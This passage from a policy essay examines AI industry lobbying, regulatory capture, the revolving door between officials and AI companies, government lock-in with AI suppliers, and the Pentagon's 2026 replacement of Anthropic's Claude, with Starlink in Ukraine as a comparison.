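The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a reason to expect that difference in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow such rules, so politicians gain little from mastering them and tend to defer to managers, who know the subject and lobby steadily. Managers mostly got the rules they wanted. They did worse on executive pay, which newspapers covered heavily and voters understood. Culpepper concluded that business usually wins when few voters follow an issue but can lose once many do. Stigler's theory attributes the public's passivity largely to the size of each person's loss,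 whereas Culpepper's gives most weight to public attention, which can change quickly.

Leading the Future planned to run advertisements about issues such as immigration and the economy, even if they never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. It seems to have seen an advantage in not drawing attention to AI. The pro-regulation side was hardly more open. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted super PACs with names such as "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values", both in Public First's network. Neither name mentions AI.

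AI became a prominent political issue anyway, mostly because of data centres. People blamed them for higher electricity bills, and by August candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other polls found that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their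 votes. These findings may both be right, because a voter can call something a major factor without putting it first.

Much of this fits Culpepper's theory. The super PACs withdrew from contested races as public hostility grew. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres.

The AI industry's clearest defeat came in July 2025, before AI was a major election issue, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many governors and state attorneys general had fought the moratorium, which would have taken away their own powers. Organised officials can apparently defeat an industry even when most voters are not paying attention.

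The public has also paid much more attention to some parts of AI policy than others. A voter who is furious about an electricity bill may have no view on how soon a developer should report that an agent broke into another company's computers. Legislators will settle such details in committee, where companies know the subject better than almost anyone else. Issue One claims that Meta tried behind the scenes to add legal immunity for the industry to a children's safety bill. If that is true, Meta was relying on the kind of public inattention that Culpepper described, even though children's safety is one of the most prominent issues in technology policy.

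### What companies asked for and what they got

After losing in the Senate, opponents of state AI laws had more success with the president. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, all among the biggest spenders on technology lobbying, had argued that different laws in every state would be too hard to follow. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a year later Congress had still not passed a statute to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

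States have responded differently to the industry's pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, although Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the start. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

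In California and New York, the companies got weaker laws but could not block them entirely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a lighter law that Anthropic had endorsed, which relies mainly on disclosure.

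New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and prohibited the release of high-risk models, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about nine days after Trump's order, but only after negotiating changes. The final law drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It still gives companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

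The EU came closer to giving companies what they had requested. Its AI Act was due to impose duties from August 2026 on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed a delay, which became law in July 2026. Most of the duties will now begin in December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into regulated products will begin in August 2028. Lobbying was only one cause of the delay. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready, and several governments also wanted more time. The delay mainly helps companies that sell or use AI for particular tasks, and it left in place the separate duties for makers of general-purpose models.

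In the White House accord of September 2026, six frontier developers promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and no official can fine a company for breaking it. A developer that expects a strict law has good reason to sign such a promise, because legislators may then feel less urgency to act. Signing could also make a strict law easier to pass, because a company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them would be ruinous.

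These results closely resemble what Baumgartner and his colleagues found. The companies have been better at delaying and weakening rules than at getting Congress to pass the one law they most wanted. In the United States they can often succeed by blocking legislation, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. As long as there is no federal AI law, a developer that doesn't want one only has to prevent agreement.

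But the companies would not get a national law that replaces state ones by blocking bills. The draft bill on private auditors that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would also override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan proposed making the federal law only a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

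### Why a company would ask for rules

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its chief executive had told senators in May 2023 that a federal agency should license powerful models. The next month, TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. These positions are consistent if the company wants strict rules for the most dangerous future models and light ones for today's products. They would also suit a company that wanted credit for supporting regulation while avoiding its burdens.

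The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. In parts of the American South, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. A single AI company can contain both kinds of supporter. Its researchers may fear a catastrophe while its lawyers notice that the proposed rule would be harder on a rival.

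Anthropic has paid for a campaign for stricter rules that would apply to itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publishing research on AI accidents in 2016, five years before the company existed, so it is hard to believe that he invented his concern about safety to sell Claude. But Anthropic also sells to cautious corporate customers, who may value a reputation for safety, and rules built around practices it already follows would cost it less than they would cost its competitors.

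The content of the rules is better evidence of capture than anyone's motives. In Stigler's theory, an established industry wants regulation that keeps newcomers out. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, far more than an ordinary start-up can afford, so it would burden the large companies suspected of capture and leave small ones alone. This could change as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies cross the threshold, so it would be suspicious if the largest developers later opposed raising the threshold.

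Trahan's proposal offers another way to test OpenAI's call for regulation. A national law benefits a developer more if it replaces the state laws. If OpenAI supported a federal minimum that left stricter state laws standing, it would be giving up that advantage, and its call for regulation would be easier to believe. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of the computer industry's trade association said on 1 December that overriding state laws was not an objective for its own sake, and that companies wanted a consistent national approach. A federal minimum would not give them that consistency, because states could still set stricter rules.

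Accusations of capture can also serve commercial interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state AI bills. Sacks had been a technology investor, and investors in AI companies gain when states pass no rules. People who distrust big companies are especially likely to believe such accusations, even when acting on them would leave those companies with fewer obligations.

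Opponents of regulation also appeal to the public interest by citing the race with China. Leading the Future, for example, said that the RAISE Act would open the door for China to win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race to present any safety rule as helping a rival power. He contends that a lead in AI lasts only months, too short a time to justify giving up lasting safeguards, and cites a measured gap between the best American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. This will not persuade critics who believe that even a few months could be decisive, but they still need to show that the particular rule would slow American developers.

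Under Carpenter and Moss's test, anyone who says that a rule, or the lack of one, results from capture by a company has to explain how it leaves the public worse off. That will be difficult for anyone who objects on these grounds to making the largest developers report serious accidents.

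## Do close ties between officials and AI companies amount to capture?

Officials and AI companies have many ties that do not appear in records of lobbying or election spending. Officials and company staff attend the same dinners, rely on the same researchers and often move between government and industry jobs. These ties could bias officials even if no money changes hands, but they are also one of the main ways governments learn about the technology.

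### Influence without payment

A company gains a lot if it can choose which questions officials discuss. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that developers steer debate towards the text and images their products generate, so that police, military and surveillance uses get less attention. Companies can also publish their own safety practices before legislators have drafted any rules. Even if those practices are sensible, legislators may then start drafting a law from a version the companies chose.

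Companies also supply expertise. Dickinson points out that policymakers who know they don't understand the technology turn to people who do, and many of those people work for the dominant companies. Some companies help pay for technical staff in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This may be because such staff absorb the industry's outlook, or because people who understand AI are better at spotting unworkable rules.

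Universities seldom have enough computing power to study the largest models, so many academics depend on companies for it. A company can benefit from this without changing any researcher's mind, by offering grants, professorships or seats on advisory boards to academics who already agree with it. These academics can remain honest, but officials will hear from them more often than from their critics.

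Some officials enjoy being close to successful people. One interviewee described politicians who wanted to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who come to share an industry's views through admiration, friendship or a sense of belonging to the same group. An official may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there one day, even if it has never offered them a job.

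### What interviews and news articles can show

To find out which of these channels matter most in American AI policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine.

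Interviews like these can uncover conversations that leave no public record. But the sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They disagreed about whether the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it oversees or buys from, was already a problem.

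In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings, sponsored research and disregard for existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 articles. They had collected 25 of the articles because those dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories, sampled from coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

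The choice of articles made a large difference. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40 per cent of the articles they collected but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. Labelling the articles also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled the differences by discussion.

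News reports can show that an official changed jobs or that a company asked for an exemption. They are less useful for measuring influence that is most effective when journalists don't notice it. Birhane and colleagues also count a private meeting as a mechanism of capture even if the official ignored everything the company said. They acknowledge that their results do not show whether these mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their evidence shows that companies have many opportunities to influence policy. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, they would also need evidence that officials made worse decisions as a result.

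### Who has changed sides

Chris Liddell held senior posts at Microsoft and General Motors, became a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, and joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and is now the White House science adviser.

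Dean Ball worked at the White House in 2025 and helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan. Financial News (2026) reports that he joined OpenAI in July 2026. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he leads a team there that works on policy and the company's own governance, and describes him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. He took the job almost a year after leaving office, so it is poor evidence that he was trying to please OpenAI when he helped draft the plan.

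The companies hire from both parties. According to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, Anthropic has recruited at least three former members of President Biden's National Security Council staff and Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI's recent hires for its work with state governments include a former Obama administration official who is the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, and a Republican who had worked with the speaker of Georgia's House. A company that hires this way probably wants people whom officials will listen to, whichever party is in power.

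American law mainly restricts what former officials may say to the government. They may never represent an employer before it on a specific contract, case or similar matter in which they took a substantial part. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. But the law generally lets former officials advise a company behind the scenes right away, and the lifetime ban does not cover broad policy such as a national AI strategy.

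People who move into government face a different rule, a criminal statute that bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. David Sacks received one when he became Trump's AI adviser. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 investments with ties to AI that he still held directly or through his firm. Sacks denied a conflict of interest. He left in 2026 for a presidential council of science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

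In Britain, the technology investor Matt Clifford tried to hold a public post and an industry job at the same time. He had advised two prime ministers and was the main author of the country's AI action plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, including work on AI. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its relations with governments outside the United States. It said he would remain ARIA's chair, according to Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*.

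Officials had known about Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic since 31 July, the science minister told a parliamentary committee in a letter (McDonald, 2026). They applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and decided that he could stay as ARIA's chair if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic. He resigned four days after the announcement, but the minister let him continue until 6 November while officials began looking for a successor. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. Members of Parliament wanted to know how officials had cleared the arrangement (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026), and the committee's chair said that questions remained even after he resigned (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

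The former British prime minister Rishi Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic. Ministers must seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving office. The committee that reviewed such jobs at the time told Sunak not to lobby the government until July 2026, when his two years ended, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. George Osborne, a former finance minister, joined OpenAI more than nine years after leaving government, so the rules no longer applied to him.

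A French case comes closer to showing an attempt to change a law. Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, helped found the AI developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements, according to Wei and colleagues. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that underlie many AI products. The final law kept binding rules but exempted openly released models, such as many of Mistral's, from some of them. O's contacts may well have helped Mistral, but the French government had its own reasons to protect one of the few European companies competing with American developers.

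### Does the revolving door change decisions?

The best evidence comes from other fields. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists lost a contact but kept their knowledge of legislation. The revenue they brought in fell by 24 per cent, about $182,000 a year. The fall was immediate and lasting, and larger if the senator had been powerful.

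Clients were therefore paying partly for access, and probably also for knowledge and other contacts, since most of the revenue remained. But the study measures what clients thought access was worth, not whether senators voted differently because of it.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann came closer to measuring officials' decisions in a 2018 study of American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms where they might have wanted to work. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Later inventors cited these patents less often, which suggests that some of the inventions did not deserve patents.

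The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials tougher. In a study published in 2015, Ed deHaan and three colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively than those who stayed, perhaps to show their skill, although some lawyers based in Washington may have been more lenient. Law firms want to hire lawyers who win, and a trial lawyer's victories are public. A patent examiner's work gets much less attention, and the applicant mainly wants a patent.

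If the same applies to AI, the risk depends on what officials do. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model becomes more attractive to every developer, so the prospect of an industry job may encourage good work. An official who drafts an exemption can more easily please one company without anyone noticing. A ban on officials taking industry jobs would affect both, although the second is much more worrying.

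A ban would also do harm because much of the relevant knowledge is inside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. The institute has nevertheless found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A government that refused to hire such people, or forbade them to return to industry, would struggle to recruit good testers and would depend even more on what companies chose to tell it.

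Narrower rules would keep most of the benefit. Officials could sell their AI shares before taking office, stay out of decisions about recent employers and wait longer after leaving before lobbying former colleagues. These rules need competent enforcement, and one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

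### Companies and states as partners

When Clifford joined Anthropic, he said that companies and governments would make the most important decisions about AI together. On this view, the two sides are partners, so close ties between them are to be expected, and calling those ties capture is misleading.

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) criticises accounts that treat every gain for a company as a loss for the state. It describes four possibilities, since states and companies can each strengthen or weaken the other. The EU's digital laws weaken companies, for example, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek strengthens its government by censoring politically sensitive subjects and supplying technology for public services and surveillance.

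Singh and Reuel's example of a state strengthening companies is Stargate, a plan announced at the White House in January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. They describe the money as an Energy Department investment in one place and a public-private partnership in another, but the named investors were private companies and a fund backed by the Abu Dhabi state. The US government offered political support and help with permits, which gave it much less control than an owner would have. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power and little evidence about long-term effects. A government that gains a useful surveillance system, for example, may later depend on the company that built it.

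Their argument is right about the relationship but does not rule out capture or joint rule. Recent deals with chipmakers show how both partners might gain at the public's expense. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China and raised the share to 25 per cent. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration turned the charge into a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

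The arrangement gives Nvidia a market and the Treasury money. But the government had restricted these sales because it thought they could strengthen China's armed forces, and taking a share of the revenue does not reduce that danger. The revenue gives officials a financial reason to approve exports that they would otherwise have to justify on security grounds. That would harm the public even if nobody at Nvidia had lobbied for the charge.

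Owning shares in a company does not automatically give the state control of it either. The US government obtained its 10 per cent of Intel mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised the company. It has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. By contrast, a fund linked to the Chinese state bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

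### When leaders capture companies

Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign over his ties to China. The executive met Trump, agreed to the deal and kept his job. The shares at least belong to the public, and control of them will pass to future presidents. But a president who can threaten an executive into giving up shares might use the same method to obtain something for himself or his party.

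Some payments by technology companies have already benefited Trump more directly. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube suspended his accounts, and he sued all three. Many lawyers thought the suits were weak because the Constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government, not private companies. A judge dismissed the suit against Twitter, but all three companies settled in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Meta paid $25 million, of which $22 million went towards his presidential library. YouTube paid $24.5 million, most of it for a new White House ballroom.

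The settlements do not prove that the companies received anything in return. The Federal Trade Commission took Meta to trial over an alleged monopoly less than three months after Meta settled. The companies also had good reason to fear a president who could influence their mergers, contracts and export licences. If they paid out of fear, the payments would be a sign of the state's power over them, though the public gained very little from the money.

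Leaders can also use companies for partisan ends. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion, which his party opposes, as a threat to accuracy, though a government may reasonably want impartial software. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic in retaliation for its public criticism, and that punishment could similarly put pressure on developers that disagree with the administration. In China, developers must produce models that uphold "core socialist values", so the ruling party's preferences have the force of law.

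Public control means using the state's power for purposes the public can examine and change. A law requiring every large developer to report accidents applies to the president's friends as well as his critics. Courts can review how officials enforce it, and voters can elect legislators who will repeal it. A private understanding between a leader and an executive has none of these protections, even if the leader won an election.

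This complicates Aschenbrenner's case for putting advanced AI under an elected government. A president who could direct a developer without restraint from Congress or the courts might use its models to watch opponents or influence elections, which would make him harder for voters to remove.

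## Could the US government become unable to do without its AI suppliers?

Before an agency signs a contract, it can usually choose among several suppliers. Afterwards, its staff learn one product, its engineers connect that product to the agency's data, and security officials certify the result. Switching would mean repeating much of this work. The agency is then locked in, meaning that its dependence on the supplier has become slow or expensive to end. Economists call it hold-up when the supplier uses this lock-in to demand better terms than it could have got at the start.

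In a 1978 article on hold-up, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the example of General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. They argued that Fisher exploited the contract when demand soared, keeping its prices high and refusing to build plants next to GM's, until GM bought the whole company in 1926. Ronald Coase and others later examined the records and concluded that Fisher had not held GM up. The logic of hold-up does not depend on this case, but the dispute is a reminder that a customer who complains of hold-up may simply dislike the price.

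Whichever side would lose less if the government and its supplier parted has more leverage. The government's loss, G, includes interrupted work and the cost of new software and retraining. The supplier's loss, S, includes lost profit, a damaged reputation and any penalties that officials can impose. If both sides bargain equally well, they will split equally what they save by staying together, and the supplier can raise its total price by (G − S) ÷ 2. If the result is negative, the government can get a discount of that size.

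The numbers below are invented. In the first case, the government relies on one supplier. In the second, it has already tested and connected four suppliers that do the work equally well.

| Invented example | One supplier | Four interchangeable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to replace the supplier | 18 months | 1 month |
| Lost work, at $50 million a month | $900 million | $50 million |
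| New software and retraining | $300 million | $10 million |
| Government's cost of losing the supplier (G) | $1,200 million | $60 million |
| Supplier's cost of losing the government (S) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Change in price, (G − S) ÷ 2 | $500 million more | $70 million less |

To get the discount, the government has to pay in advance to keep all four suppliers connected and certified, which can look like waste for years. A supplier may also want something other than money, such as a limit on how officials use its product or a promise not to enforce a rule. If officials believe the supplier would really leave, they would do better to agree to any concession that hurts them less than G.

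Suppliers sometimes charge very little at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. They may have wanted publicity, or expected agencies to pay much more later rather than switch. Microsoft had similarly given agencies free security upgrades in 2021, after a major hack. According to a 2024 ProPublica investigation, the company knew at the time that many agencies would find it hard to leave once the free period ended.

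### Chips, clouds, models and software

Nvidia designs most of the chips that run advanced AI. Estimates of its share vary from roughly 60 per cent of installed computing power to more than 80 per cent of sales, partly because Google builds chips mainly for its own use. Google, Amazon and AMD offer alternatives, but they depend on many of the same factories as Nvidia. Barnett notes that a small number of plants produce nearly all high-end AI chips. Most belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which needs machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Replacing those plants would take at least several years. But chips keep working after delivery, so a chipmaker can usually cut off only future supply.

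Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. In 2019 the Pentagon awarded a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. In 2022 it spread up to $9 billion of work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies can compete for each new project, but moving an existing system from one cloud to another is slow.

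The government has more choice among models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. SpaceX had already bought xAI, which makes the Grok models. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether all eight were already cleared to operate on those networks. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, in its first five months.

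Software built on top of the models is much harder to replace than the models themselves. The main example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets. The Pentagon kept Maven when it removed Claude from the system. Palantir's Maven contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. In August 2025 the US Army also merged 75 contracts into a single agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years.

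### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic was a rare test of how quickly a government can change its AI supplier. When the dispute began, Claude was the only frontier model in the department's classified work. Analysts used it through Maven to sort intelligence and identify possible targets, and officials used it for one-page briefs for their superiors. Programmers relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On 6 March 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. The public does not know what Claude did in those systems, or whether it was in all of them.

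The ban came one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war. Fortune (2026) reported a week later that Claude was still helping to identify targets at a rapid pace. Davies could approve exemptions for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The Pentagon has not said how many she has granted.

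Some staff resisted the order to replace Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a contractor who called Claude the best model available and said the department's career IT staff hated the order. Some employees delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to automate their work. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. Other staff obeyed at once and went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

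Defense Secretary Hegseth's six-month deadline, which would have ended on 27 August, also slipped. Davies's first memo moved it to 2 September and a second, in April, to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

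The replacement therefore took just over seven months. That was faster than at least one experienced supplier expected: the head of a government contractor had predicted in March that certifying a new system could take 12 to 18 months. Michael said in September that Palantir had moved all of its Maven work "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Perhaps Palantir had switched Maven's main functions while other teams kept using Claude, but no public record settles the question.

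The Pentagon may not have stopped using Anthropic's products entirely. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether it used Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer doesn't rule out other uses. The likeliest exception is Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, which the National Security Agency was using by April despite the ban. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that other parts of the department were using it too. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" and said he expected OpenAI, xAI and Google to match it soon, according to Business Today (2026). The Pentagon was thus willing to give up Claude where competitors could replace it, but at least one of its agencies kept using Mythos, which no competitor had yet matched.

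OpenAI and xAI took over much of the work. Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. The contractor who praised Claude in March had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may be right, since xAI had six months to improve Grok, but Michael also had a strong incentive to present the change as a success.

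Not all of the new suppliers accepted unlimited use either. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. These terms sound very close to what Anthropic had asked for, but Altman added that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy, so the department may have conceded nothing by agreeing to them. Google's contract reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

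The Pentagon has not published the total cost of replacing Claude. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven that were built around Claude, and developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. Losing Claude explains only part of that gap, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. If anyone has measured the effect on military operations, the results are secret.

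By the comparison of G and S, Anthropic seemed to have the stronger bargaining position in February. It supplied the only frontier model on the classified networks, and the contract brought in at most $100 million a year. In November the company raised $81.3 billion from a public share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But a company can use a customer's dependence to extract concessions only if it is prepared to leave abruptly. Anthropic never threatened to do that, had offered to help with the change, and could not switch off models it had already installed. The Pentagon therefore kept a working product while it looked for another, and avoided the full disruption of losing its only supplier in the middle of a war.

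Officials also tried to increase what Anthropic stood to lose by designating it a supply-chain risk, which threatened far more of its revenue than the contract was worth. In October Michael said that export controls could rein in AI developers and that Anthropic would not return to the Pentagon (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake was relying on a single model, whichever company made it.

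### Starlink in Ukraine

A company that runs a service itself can interrupt it much more easily than Anthropic could have disabled Claude. Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. It reached Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, after Russian hackers disabled another satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Ukrainian soldiers soon depended on Starlink to direct artillery and drones.

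In 2022 a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet near Crimea failed. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote the next year that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage in the area as the drones approached. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction. On Musk's account, he refused to extend a service, which is different from cutting off someone who is already using it.

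In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. It said that at least a hundred terminals lost service, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Neither side has published the network records that could settle the matter.

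SpaceX also asked the Pentagon for money. In September 2022 it said it could not keep funding its service in Ukraine indefinitely, and estimated that the next 12 months would cost nearly $400 million. Musk dropped the demand soon after CNN reported it, and the Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023. This resembles hold-up, where a supplier exploits a customer's dependence, because Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to. But SpaceX had donated part of the service, and asking to be paid for work is not necessarily exploitation.

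Whether an AI supplier has the same power as SpaceX depends on who runs the computers. If the Pentagon runs a model on its own secure machines, the supplier can withhold only the next version. If the supplier runs the model remotely, it can in principle restrict or stop the service as quickly as SpaceX can. OpenAI's agreement covered only cloud systems, not equipment such as drones. The public does not know who can change or suspend the model on those cloud systems, so it is hard to tell whether replacing Claude made the Pentagon less vulnerable to interruption.

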